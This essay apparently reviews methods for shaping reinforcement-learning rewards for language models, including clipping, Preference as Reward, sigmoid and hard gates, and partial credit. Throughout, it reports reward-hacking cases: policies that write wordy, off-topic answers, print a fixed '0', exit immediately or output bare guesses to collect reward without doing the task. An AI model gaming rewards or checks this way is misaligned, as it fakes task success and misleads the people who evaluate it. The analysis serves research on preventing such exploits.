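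The benchmark is less informative about how well IPO could perform with careful tuning. It lists one penalty setting for IPO across all nine tasks, while CSPO's correction strength differs between locomotion and navigation. Liu and colleagues recommend searching for t, and tuning it for each task might have produced fewer violations. None of these barrier experiments involved a language model, so they are only indirect evidence of how a barrier would work with one.

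## What do reward clipping and saturation prevent?

A sigmoid gate, a hinge penalty and a log barrier all depend on the gate score, so each can push a policy back towards the limit. Clipping and saturation only reduce what a policy gains from a higher reward, so a policy that is already past the limit loses nothing by staying there.

### What a cap does to the incentive

In the toy problem, capping the reward at 3 gives min(4x − x², 3). The uncapped reward is 3 at x = 1 and x = 3 and higher in between, so every x from 1 to 3 earns the same capped reward. A policy that starts at x = 0 climbs to 1, where the reward stops increasing, and one that starts at 2.5 stays there because the reward around it is flat.

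On this flat stretch, a weak second incentive determines where the policy settles (own calculations). Suppose the developer subtracts 0.1x² as a penalty for drifting from an original model at x = 0. The policy then settles at 1 with the cap and at 1.82 without it. If another part of the reward adds 0.1x instead, the policy settles at 3 with the cap and at 2.05 without it, because the capped reward stays flat when the raw reward starts to fall at x = 2.

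A policy whose responses vary also overshoots the cap. If x has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, half the responses fall short of the cap, so the expected reward still rises with the average, at a slope of 1.16. At an average of 1.4, the slope is still 0.05.

A gradually saturating reward leaves the best x unchanged. The sigmoid σ(4x − x²) ranks all values of x exactly as the raw reward does, so it also peaks at x = 2. But going from x = 1 to x = 2 adds only 0.03 to the sigmoid, compared with 1 for the raw reward. With the same drift penalty of 0.1x², the policy settles at x = 0.80, partly because the sigmoid's smaller scale gives the penalty more weight.

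Caps are most useful against exploits that yield far more reward than the intended behavior. The earlier exploit, worth 10 at x = 3, defeated a hinge penalty with λ = 3, but capping the reward at 3 makes it worth no more than x = 1. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that capping can prevent unlikely strategies with extreme rewards but can't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. Closing its eyes earns the robot only the ordinary full reward for a clean room, which is within the cap. The paper adds that developers might need to cap the total reward instead of the reward at each step.

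### Clipping in Atari games

Reward clipping was first used in deep reinforcement learning to limit the size of error signals and make it easier to use one learning rate for games with very different score scales. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained agents on seven such games, setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. According to the paper, this could hurt performance because the agent can't distinguish large rewards from small ones.

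In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100, as *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) points out, but clipping reduces both rewards to 1. Four pellets then give a reward of 4 and a 100-point ghost gives 1, although both add 100 points to the score (own calculation). Clipping each step's reward can therefore change which of two playthroughs gives the agent more reward, whereas capping the total score could at most make them tie. The paper's alternative, Pop-Art, adaptively normalises the values the network learns to predict, so the agent can learn from the original rewards.

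Developers later applied reward clipping to language models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) recommends combining a loose clip with other constraints on the policy, because developers have only a few attempts to find the best bound and the reward model does not always agree with human evaluators.

### Errors at the top of the scale

With a drift penalty of weight γ, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/γ), so an overrated response can end up with most of the probability. Suppose an exploit starts with a probability of 1 percent and all other responses score 0. With γ = 1, a score of 5 raises the exploit's probability to 60 percent, and a score of 10 to 99.6 percent. Capping the score at 2 limits the probability to 6.9 percent in both cases (own calculation).

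*Chasing the Tail* (2025) uses the same exponential to argue that over-optimisation comes mainly from reward errors among the highest-scoring responses. This supports flattening the top of the reward, but the paper's remedy is to write new scoring criteria that separate the best responses more accurately. In its analysis, a reward that correctly ranks roughly the top 40 percent of responses is already close to optimal. A cap discards the ranking of responses that score above it, including any part that was correct.

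GRPO can amplify a single error of this kind. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a useful answer 8 and a wordy one full of buzzwords 20, which raises the mean score of the four answers in the group to 9. The useful answer then has an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one 1.66. The paper's solution is to give less weight to scores that the reward model is unsure about. A cap at 8 would instead give both answers the same advantage, about 0.9 (own calculation), so training would no longer discourage the useful answer but would still encourage the wordy one.

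### Preference as Reward

The most detailed comparison of these methods comes from Fu and colleagues, whose own method is called Preference as Reward (PAR). Its reward is

σ(r − r_ref)

where r is the response's score and r_ref that of a reference response from the starting model, so the reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. By default PAR averages the result over ten references per prompt, but one worked about as well.

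The reward is designed to be bounded and to rise quickly at first, then level off. Training begins from the model that wrote the references, so r − r_ref starts near 0, where the sigmoid is steepest.

For the main comparison, they fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained a reward model of the same size that picked the preferred answer about 70 percent of the time. They then ran PPO with each method for one pass through about 33,000 examples. DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored them from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, a two-turn conversation test. The win rates below adjust for answer length.

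| Method | Treatment of the reward | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| PAR | Sigmoid of the score minus a reference | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |
| Min-max | Rescaled by the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| WARM | Score from an average of five reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Log-sigmoid | Logarithm of a sigmoid gate | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
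| Raw reward | None | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardised | Running mean subtracted, then divided by the running standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clip | Held within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |

Two other methods that change how the reward model is trained also finished at 0 percent. The failures were obvious, as in an example from a separate raw-reward run on another dataset. A user asked for help comparing the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, but the model praised the Caribbean's beaches and snorkelling at length and never compared prices.

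The log-sigmoid transformation far outperformed the raw reward, as it did for Wang and colleagues, but answers from the model trained with it won slightly less often than the starting model's. One possible reason is that its reference, the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, is higher than a typical PAR reference. If those scores have a standard deviation of 1, the log-sigmoid's slope is 2.7 times PAR's for a response 3 points above their mean (own calculation), so it keeps rewarding higher scores for longer. It also has no lower bound, only an upper one. Fu and colleagues asked only for an upper bound in an earlier abstract, but they ask for a bounded reward in the current version.

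When Fu and colleagues trained the three most successful methods for a second epoch, the win rates of min-max scaling and WARM declined, while PAR's stayed high. They interpret this as a delay in reward hacking. The formula supports that reading, because PAR weakens the incentive to seek higher scores but does not remove it. A response 6 points above its reference gets a reward only 0.045 higher than one 3 points above, but the drift penalty's coefficient was just 0.005. The best policy under PAR would therefore still multiply the higher-scoring response's probability, relative to the other's, by about 8,000 (own calculation).

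### Why one clip failed and another helped

Clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running mean left the win rate at 0 percent, but a fixed ceiling, such as min(r, 5.0), reduced hacking. A plausible explanation is that the clipping window moves with the policy's scores. If the mean score is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the ceiling is 1. Once training has raised the mean to 4, the ceiling is about 5, so the policy can always increase its reward by pushing scores higher. A fixed ceiling stays at 5 however far the scores rise. Fu and colleagues neither explain why the clip failed nor test a version with a fixed window, so this is only a hypothesis.

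Results for the other methods with running statistics partly support it. Standardisation also failed, but min-max scaling did well, even though it too updates its limits during training. Min-max scaling may have done better because it always returns a value between 0 and 1. Each new record score widens the range, so a further point adds less to the scaled score. If the scores have ranged from −2 to 2, a point adds 0.25, but after a score of 10 it adds only 0.083 (own calculation).

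The clip's floor could also have contributed. All responses more than one standard deviation below the mean get the same reward, so training doesn't distinguish a poor answer from gibberish.

### A sigmoid in the wrong place

To test the second principle, Fu and colleagues moved the sigmoid to the right and made it three times as steep:

σ(3(x − 3))

where x is the score before shaping. The policy learned slowly at first and hacked the reward later. If x is the score above the reference, as in PAR, the slopes of the two curves are (own calculation):

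| Score above the reference | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| Shifted sigmoid | 0.0004 | 0.007 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.007 |

The shifted sigmoid gives almost no incentive at the start of training and its strongest incentive 3 points above the reference, where the reward model's scores are less trustworthy. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted preferences agreed with DeepSeek-V3's judgements until the predicted preference reached about 0.8, which is a score 1.4 points above the reference. PAR gives 60 percent of the available increase in reward before that point, but the shifted sigmoid gives less than 1 percent (own calculation). The shifted sigmoid therefore mostly rewards score gains that DeepSeek-V3 may not rate as improvements.

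The test changed position and steepness together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Position clearly matters, though, because across several sigmoid-like curves, versions that subtracted a reference score won more often than those that did not.

*SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the sigmoid for a related reason. It fine-tunes video generators with a reward from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real videos from generated ones. It uses the discriminator's raw output, clipped to a fixed range, because a sigmoid would flatten the reward whenever the discriminator was confident. For example, raw outputs of −6 and −4 differ by 2, but their sigmoids differ by only 0.016 (own calculation). *SHIFT* subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so that difference would stay small. PAR avoids the problem at the start of training because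 its reference puts the policy on the steep part of the sigmoid.

### Other models and the role of the critic

Fu and colleagues also compared PAR with the raw reward on four models, this time using the HH-RLHF dialogue dataset and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Besides PPO and GRPO, they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which has a value model, as PPO does, but doesn't clip its updates. The percentages are win rates against the starting model.

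| Model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Raw reward hacked, PAR improved steadily | Raw fell to 40%, PAR stayed near 74% | Both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Raw fell to 0%, PAR stable | Raw fell to 0%, PAR improved modestly | Both hacked mildly near the end |
| Llama3.1-8B | Raw collapsed, PAR stayed above 60% | Both stable | Raw ended at 52%, PAR near 62% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improved gradually | Both stable, with little gain | Raw ended at 84%, PAR at 81% |

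PAR made the largest difference with PPO and A2C. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the critic, or value model, which learns to predict returns by minimising its squared error. They argue that very large rewards make returns more variable and harder to predict, which leads to unreliable advantages and overly aggressive updates. GRPO has no critic, so a bounded reward should help it less.

Their theorem offers little support for this account. It bounds the variance of the return by 1/(1 − g)², where g is the discount factor for later rewards. At their setting of 0.999, the bound is one million. Ignoring the drift penalties, the variance is far below that, at most 0.25, because PAR gives a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each response (own calculation). They also point to the critic's smaller and steadier loss under PAR, but the loss depends on the scale of the rewards. Halving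 every reward would quarter the loss even if the critic's predictions were no better.

Group normalisation could also explain the smaller effect under GRPO, because it enlarges the small differences that saturation leaves. If five responses score 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 points above the reference, PAR narrows the gap between the best and the worst from 2 to 0.04. After normalisation, the best still has an advantage of 1.08, compared with 1.41 for the raw reward (own calculation). An algorithm with neither a critic nor division by the group's standard deviation could separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include one. The critic can't be the full explanation, though, because PAR reduced hacking with Llama under GRPO, which has no critic.

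### How much the comparison can show

The main comparison uses one 2-billion-parameter model and one judge, and reports a single figure per method without a margin of error. The gap between PAR and the raw reward is too large to be due to chance, but the 3.8-point gap between PAR and min-max scaling could be.

The raw-reward run was also an easy baseline to beat. Its drift penalty had a coefficient of only 0.005. In a separate test by Fu and colleagues, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate, but the benchmark table has no raw-reward run with a stronger penalty. The table also compares models at the end of the epoch, after the raw reward had ruined its policy. When Fu and colleagues compared the best checkpoint of each run, PAR had only a limited effect. A developer who stopped raw-reward training at the right moment could therefore get a similar model. PAR makes that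 moment easier to find, because the win rate stays high for longer and the reward levels off, which signals when to stop.

Two of the authors checked the automatic judge, GPT-5-nano, by rating 200 pairs of answers from PAR's run on HH-RLHF with Gemma2-2B. One preferred the trained model's answers 70 percent of the time and the other 71.5 percent, close to the judge's 68.5 percent. Each agreed with the judge on about three-quarters of the pairs. They did not check DeepSeek-V3 or any of the competing methods.

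There is little independent evidence. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *GEOALIGN*, used PAR as a baseline when training Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on dialogue and mathematics. Their method uses the model's internal representations to find high-reward responses that would push the policy in a different direction from the rest of the batch, and replaces them with other responses to the same prompt. They report that it outperformed PAR. That result challenges PAR's ranking among remedies, but it doesn't contradict the finding that saturation can prevent a collapse. Qwen3 is also the model family in which Fu and colleagues saw the least benefit.

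The mathematics half of that comparison may provide no evidence about saturation. Its rewards were 0 or 1, so PAR gives exactly the same advantages as the raw reward if every response to a prompt has the same references and the algorithm applies GRPO's normalisation.

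## Does a softer gate remove the exploit or move it?

Saturation limits what a policy gains from excessively high scores. But a soft gate also gives partial reward to scores too low to pass a hard cutoff, which the policy can exploit.

Suppose the scorer has a flaw: a reassuring phrase adds 0.1 to a response's safety score without making the response any safer. The cutoff is 0.8 and the full reward is 1. Adding the phrase then raises the reward by these amounts (own calculation):

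| Safety score without and with the phrase | Hard gate | Sigmoid, τ = 0.05 | Sigmoid, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 → 0.65 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.65 → 0.75 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 → 0.85 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 0.85 → 0.95 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

With a hard gate, the phrase helps only the responses it moves past the cutoff, and each of those gains the whole reward. With a soft gate, those responses gain less and all the others gain something. If the scale extends far enough in both directions, the gains along it add up to 1 in every column, because each gate rises from 0 to 1. Softening the gate therefore spreads the gain from a scoring flaw over more responses without reducing the total. That helps if most of the policy's responses are just below the cutoff, but if most are well below it, the soft gate creates an incentive to use the phrase where the hard gate created none.

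A soft gate can also train a policy toward the wrong responses even when the scorer is accurate. The policy may settle on responses that reliably but narrowly fail, because those earn more reward than serious attempts that usually fail by a lot.

### When a near miss pays more than an honest attempt

Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability p and earns 1, and otherwise earns nothing. A near-miss strategy always scores d below the cutoff, so a sigmoid gate gives it 1/(1 + e^(d/τ)). Honest attempts earn p on average. If p is below one half, the near miss pays more when

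τ > d / ln((1 − p)/p)

If p is at least one half, the honest attempt receives more reward at every temperature, because a sigmoid gate always gives a failing response less than half the reward.

The second column of the table applies this formula with d = 1. The other two change one assumption each (own calculations):

| Chance that an honest attempt passes | Near miss pays more if τ is above | If passes land exactly on the cutoff | If failed honest attempts score 3 below the cutoff |
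|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.34, up to about 18 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.78, up to about 3.1 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.72 | Never |

A weak policy, which most needs the soft signal, tolerates the least softness.

The formula assumes that a successful attempt clears the cutoff by enough to earn the full reward. An attempt that lands exactly on the cutoff earns only half, which lowers every threshold. In that case, even a policy that passes 90 percent of the time earns more from near misses at temperatures above 5.

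The formula also assumes that failed honest attempts earn nothing, but a soft gate gives them some credit. So in the last column, the near miss earns more than honest attempts do on average only within a range of temperatures. At lower temperatures, it earns too little to beat the occasional pass, and at higher ones, a failed honest attempt earns almost as much as the near miss. If failed honest attempts get as close to the cutoff as the near miss does, honest attempts always earn more on average, because some of them pass.

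The distance d matters as much as the temperature. If a policy can get within 0.1 of the cutoff without doing the task, the thresholds in the second and third columns are ten times lower.

This calculation also holds p fixed, but producing near misses might help the policy learn to pass. Shang and colleagues examine this in their theory of mediocre rewards, which assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple policy that scores each output from a list of features. If the mediocre output and the best one have similar features, raising the probability of one also tends to raise that of the other, so attraction to the mediocre output need not stop the policy from reaching the best one. If their features point in opposite directions, the policy may never reach the best output. Shang and colleagues also show that a policy generally isn't drawn to an output whose reward is below the policy's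 initial average, so near-miss credit is mainly a danger for policies that earn less than that credit.

### Programs that print "0"

In code generation, a program can run without solving the problem, so a reward for running can be exploited. *Agnostics* (2025), which trains models to write code in any programming language, tested a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without an error but gave a wrong output, and 1 for programs that passed every test. During training, the average reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from full passes. The models often labeled an answer a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed a fixed "0". They were trained on Lua, but scored lower on Lua problems than a sister model named for Fortran.

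The partial credit did not automatically favour such programs, since a failed honest attempt also earned 0.2 if it ran. Printing "0" can have a higher expected reward only because honest attempts sometimes crash or run too long. If half of the failed attempts do so, printing "0" has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of passing is below one in nine (own calculation).

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives much larger partial credit. The part of its reward that measures whether a program works is 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. These stages address a real problem, since many of the model's failures were crashes or programs with no output. But a single print statement earns 0.6, more than a sigmoid gate would give any failing response. If a real attempt either passes every test and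 earns 1 or crashes and earns 0.2, it has to pass at least half the time to match that on average (own calculation).

A developer can make such credit harder to fake by controlling how progress is measured. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives partial credit for stages such as loading data and training a model, because without it a program earns nothing unless every stage works. A separate copy of the language model inserts print statements into the agent's code, and the scorer looks for their output. According to the paper, an agent that wrote its own print statements could learn to produce the expected output without performing the steps.

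### A reliable small reward against an unreliable large one

Li and colleagues analyse a more general version of the same choice. Their model has two rewards that are each 0 or 1: a primary one, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity. The policy has three possible actions:

- The null action earns neither reward.
- The auxiliary action always earns the auxiliary reward, and earns the primary one as well with probability η.
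- The primary action earns both rewards with probability η. When it does not, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

Their first theorem covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike, gives more for one success than for none, and never gives less for two than for one. The simplest such rule is a plain sum. Under any of these rules, if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's expected updates drive the policy to the auxiliary action from any starting point. A sum lets an auxiliary success make up for a primary failure, much as a limit on average cost lets safe responses make up for unsafe ones.

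The auxiliary action wins because its expected reward is higher by

(1 − η) · (1 − ρ) · (reward for one success − reward for none)

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, a plain sum gives the auxiliary action 1.10 on average and the primary action 1.01 (own calculation). Li and colleagues followed the expected updates for these values, starting from a policy that chose the primary action 45 percent of the time and the auxiliary action 5 percent. The policy first moved towards the primary action, then away from it, and after about 10,000 updates it chose the auxiliary action 99 percent of the time.

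An obvious remedy is to give the auxiliary reward a smaller weight, w. If no response can earn both rewards, this is the near-miss problem again, with w as the near-miss credit and ρ as the chance that an honest attempt passes. The primary action has the higher expected reward whenever w is below ρ. But GRPO's normalisation changes which action wins. Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe weight for groups of eight, relative to a primary weight of 1:

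| Success rate ρ | By expected reward | GRPO, starting with 85% primary actions | GRPO, starting with 10% primary actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

GRPO tolerates larger weights than expected reward would allow when the primary task is easy, but smaller ones when it is hard. A value of 0 means the auxiliary action won at every weight tested, down to 0.001. At ρ = 0.2, this happened even when the policy started out choosing the primary action 85 percent of the time.

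This happens because normalisation cancels w in groups where no primary attempt succeeds. Suppose a group contains four near misses that earn a tiny credit and four honest attempts that earn nothing if they fail. The near misses have an average advantage of 0.74 if honest attempts pass 5 percent of the time, 0.14 if they pass 20 percent and −0.35 if they pass 40 percent (own calculation).

The thresholds from the near-miss formula are therefore too high for weak policies trained with GRPO. For p = 0.2 and d = 1, the honest attempt has the higher expected reward at any temperature below 0.72. A sigmoid gate with τ = 0.15 gives the near miss only 0.0013 credit, but in Li and colleagues' calculation the near miss still wins.

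The same cancellation weakens a claim in *What Broke & Why* about the search agent that collapsed under a plain sum. The book argues that multiplying the grounding reward by near-zero correctness removes the incentive to seek grounding without a right answer. But if all the answers in a group have the same low but positive F1, every difference in reward comes from the grounding reward and penalties, and normalisation restores those differences to full size.

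### Reweighting and gating in training

In experiments, smaller auxiliary weights delayed the collapse but usually did not prevent it. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with an auxiliary reward for negative final answers, although only about 5 percent of the true answers were negative. With every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5, almost all answers became negative, and accuracy fell to 2 or 3 percent, compared with 31 percent when correctness was the only reward. On the larger Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 prevented the collapse in this setting but not when the auxiliary reward was for brevity.

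Li and colleagues attribute the delay to the mix of easy and hard prompts. The weight still matters in groups that contain a correct answer but not on the hardest prompts, so no single weight is safe for both.

Under their own method, trust-anchored gating, the default setting gives a wrong answer 0, a correct answer 0.5, and a correct answer with the auxiliary property 1. Their second theorem shows that GRPO's expected updates then lead to the primary action from any starting point if ρ > 0 and η < 1. This holds for any positive auxiliary bonus.

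With brevity as the auxiliary reward, Qwen3-4B produced these results:

| Reward | Solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Sum of correctness and brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| Trust-anchored gating | 58.1% | 175 |

The policy trained on the sum wrote only a guessed number in the required answer format. A programming task that rewarded programs for finishing within 3 milliseconds led to a similar exploit. No correct program could run that fast, but when Qwen3-1.7B was trained on the sum, 98 percent of its programs exited almost immediately and it solved none of the problems. When trained with the gate, it solved 33.5 percent of the problems within four attempts.

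However, short wrong answers also became more common under the gate. On Qwen3-1.7B, they rose from about 7 percent of responses with correctness alone to 39 percent, and accuracy fell from 31.0 to 28.2 percent. Short wrong answers earn nothing under this gate, so the policy probably learned to answer briefly on problems it could solve and then did the same on problems it couldn't.

The gate also works only if the developer chooses the right reward to control it. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that moves the policy least from its original behaviour. They measure the change on responses from the newly trained policy, so that the measurement captures new exploits. Auxiliary rewards moved the policies 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, so the procedure chose correctness every time. The procedure assumes that at least one reward has no easy exploit.

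### What a soft version would do

The experiments include one soft combination, the sum of two log-sigmoids that Wang and colleagues proposed for helpfulness and harmlessness. It collapsed just as the plain sum did. On Qwen3-1.7B with brevity, its final accuracy was 12.5 percent, against 11.9 percent for the plain sum. But this doesn't really test softness, because with rewards of 0 or 1 each log-sigmoid can take only two values. Their sum is then a rescaled version of the plain sum, and GRPO gives both the same advantages. Li and colleagues point this out and kept the runs as a check.

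Their first theorem is more informative about soft gates. Suppose a developer multiplies two sigmoid gates, one for each reward, with a cutoff of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.25. A response that earns both rewards gets 0.78, one that earns a single reward gets 0.105, and one that earns neither gets 0.014 (own calculation). This product treats the two rewards alike and gives more for one success than for none, so the theorem applies and the policy ends up with the auxiliary action. The theorem doesn't apply to a product of two hard gates, which gives 0 for one success or none, so softening the gates restores the conditions for the failure.

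A hard product can still fail for other reasons. Li and colleagues tested one by giving each response only the smaller of its two rewards, so a response had to be both correct and short to get any reward. Both Qwen models again collapsed to bare guesses, probably because a correct but long solution gets nothing, while a guess is short and sometimes right. Trust-anchored gating avoids this by gating only the auxiliary reward, so a long correct answer keeps half the full reward.

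### Two problems out of 46

Tu and colleagues ran a direct comparison of hard and soft gates on mathematical proofs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three versions of their reward, which combines a verdict on correctness with a judge's mark from 1 to 5 for the reasoning. The test set had 46 problems (the third column is an own calculation):

| Gate on the reasoning reward | Accuracy | Equivalent number correct | Wrong answers with a mark of 3 or more |
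|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 21 | 0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 19 | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 18 | 34.2% |

The hard gate beat the soft gate by two problems, too few to rule out chance. Over three training runs, the hard gate's results ranged from 20 to 22 correct answers. Tu and colleagues also tried eight other settings for the two constants in the hard-gated reward, and these scored between 39.4 and 42.8 percent, a range that includes the soft gate's result. They take this as support for the hard gate, but it also means that a modest change to the constants can lower accuracy about as much as softening the gate does.

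The paper gives no formula for the soft gate and states only that the gate allowed wrong answers to earn a positive reward. The comparison therefore cannot show how accuracy depends on temperature.

The 0 percent in the last column probably follows from how Tu and colleagues counted. They define this column, the reward-hacking rate, as the share of wrong answers with a reasoning mark of at least 3. But a gate changes the reward, not the judge's mark, and the judge's instructions allow a wrong proof to get a 3. If no wrong proof got a 3 or higher, the average mark over all responses could be at most 3.37, even if every correct proof got a 5 (own calculation). The reported average is 3.89. The column more likely counts wrong answers that were rewarded for a high mark, which is zero under a hard gate by definition. The other two percentages would then measure how often the softer rewards gave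 credit to wrong proofs, but not whether training made such proofs more common.

The group size makes the comparison even harder to interpret. Tu and colleagues sampled only two proofs per problem, so normalisation keeps only which one got the higher reward. If the version without a gate adds 0.6 for correctness to the usual reasoning reward of up to 0.4, a wrong proof gets at most 0.3 and a correct one at least 0.7. A soft gate that also rises with the mark, and gives wrong proofs less reward than correct ones, ranks every pair in the same order. The two versions would therefore produce the same updates, and the one-problem gap between them would have to come from chance or an unreported difference in the rewards (own calculation).

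When both proofs in a pair are wrong, the hard gate gives no signal, while the other two versions favour the proof with the higher mark. If a model solves 30 percent of its training problems, 49 percent of pairs contain two wrong proofs. The hard gate discards those pairs but still did at least as well on the test set, which suggests that the marks for wrong proofs taught the model little.

### What a hard gate leaves unsolved

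A hard gate stops other rewards from making up for a failing gate score, but it cannot correct errors in that score. Two authors checked 25 of the automated judge's verdicts in the study by Tu and colleagues, and found that it had accepted one wrong proof and rejected one correct proof. Under the study's hard gate, an accepted wrong proof earns at least 0.7, and good marks for its reasoning can raise that to 1. Unit tests have the same weakness, because an incorrect program can pass an incomplete set of tests. A sigmoid gate offers little protection when an error puts a response far above the cutoff, because both gates give nearly the full reward there.

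The other weakness of a hard gate is that it provides no learning signal when every response fails. *VeriGate* (2026) argues that this can do harm if the developer also penalises drift from the original model. That penalty becomes the only source of updates on hard prompts, and the policy may drift or even unlearn what it could do. But the paper also warns that rewarding individual steps with a learned score lets a policy exploit patterns that the scorer rates highly.

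*CADENCE* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, dropped a hard correctness gate because it gave no reward to a solution with the right set-up and one arithmetic slip. The later version gives wrong answers some credit if they are numerically close to the right one. In the first 100 training steps, this raised the share of responses that earned a reward from about 49 to about 55 percent. The near-miss formula allows a very soft gate when the success rate is near one half, but an average of 49 percent can include many problems that the model almost never solves. On those problems, a guess of roughly the right size could earn more than a serious attempt.

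*CoRPO* (2025) argues that a failed response should never have a positive advantage. GRPO violates this rule whenever a graded reward scores one failure above the rest of its group. When every response in a group fails, no soft gate can satisfy the rule and still let the model learn from that group. The group's advantages add up to zero, so unless they are all zero, the best failure has a positive advantage and is reinforced.

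Reinforcing the best failed attempt is safer when partial credit requires real progress. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a program earns one-sixth of the reward for passing every test on the smallest inputs, and another sixth for each larger size it can handle. This reward is the average of six hard gates with different cutoffs. A program that prints "0" earns nothing unless "0" is the right answer to all the smallest tests. Still, the policy trained on this reward ended up solving no more problems than one trained on the corresponding pass-or-fail rewards, and a continuous version of the credit did not help either.

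*Magistral* (2025) trained a 24-billion-parameter model with a reward proportional to the fraction of tests passed, instead of a pass-or-fail reward. The aim was to waste fewer groups because all their rewards were equal. The paper warns that a proportional reward can also encourage incorrect solutions, since a program may pass many tests with the wrong method. Over 250 training steps, responses grew longer with the pass-or-fail reward than with the proportional one.

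## How sharp should the gate be?

The temperature τ of a sigmoid gate must be large enough, relative to the spread of the gate scores, that failing responses get noticeably different rewards, but small enough that near misses don't earn more than honest attempts. If honest attempts pass with probability p, and a policy can reliably score d below the cutoff without doing the task, τ has to stay below d/ln((1 − p)/p). The minimum τ can be higher than this maximum, in which case no temperature meets both requirements.

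Take the earlier group of eight failing responses, which scored between 1.6 and 4.4 units below the cutoff. Suppose the training algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, and the developer wants that standard deviation to be at least 0.01, so that the differences don't get lost among other parts of the reward. Then τ has to be at least 0.47. The upper bound depends on the policy (own calculations):

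| Honest attempts that pass | Distance of the near miss | τ at least | τ below | Can both hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.72 | Yes |
| 5% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.34 | No |
| 5% | 3 | 0.47 | 1.02 | Yes |

With a near miss at distance 1, the two bounds cross at a pass rate of about 10 percent. Below that rate, no temperature satisfies both, so the developer has to change something else. Easier prompts or some supervised fine-tuning would raise the pass rate. A gate score that is harder to raise without doing the task would increase the distance, as in the last row.

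A graded reward may also help most when pass rates are low. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) hypothesises that models can learn behaviours that are initially very unlikely if the reward credits gradual progress, such as a smaller edit distance to the target. But *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) concludes from an analysis of format rewards that a model tends to exploit this kind of credit when the problem is hard and the format is easy to follow.

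GRPO's division by the standard deviation almost removes the lower bound on τ. If the implementation adds 0.000001 to the standard deviation, τ = 0.15 still gives the eight responses 88 percent of their full advantages. The division also tightens the upper bound. I converted the safe weights that Li and colleagues calculated for GRPO into temperatures for a near miss at distance 1. If half of all honest attempts pass, any τ below 1.1 is safe, even for a policy that starts with only 10 percent honest attempts. At a pass rate of 30 percent, τ has to be below 0.75, and the policy has to start out mostly honest. At 20 percent, the near miss wins out over honest attempts at every temperature down to 0.145, the lowest that their calculation covers.

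### Noisy and drifting scores

Noise in the gate score already softens a hard gate on average, as the earlier example with normally distributed scores showed. If the scorer's random error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the hard gate's average output at each true score is close to that of a sigmoid gate with a temperature τ of about 0.06. Replacing the hard gate with a sigmoid at τ = 0.02 widens that average curve by only 6 percent, while τ = 0.1 roughly doubles its width (own calculations). A developer therefore gains little from tuning τ far below the noise level.

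The noise does not replace a soft gate, though, because each response still gets either the full reward or none. A response whose true score is 0.05 below the cutoff passes 31 percent of the time, so its reward has a standard deviation of 0.46. A sigmoid gate with τ = 0.1 reduces that to 0.20 (own calculation). Neither gate helps against a repeated error, such as the extra credit for a reassuring phrase in the earlier example.

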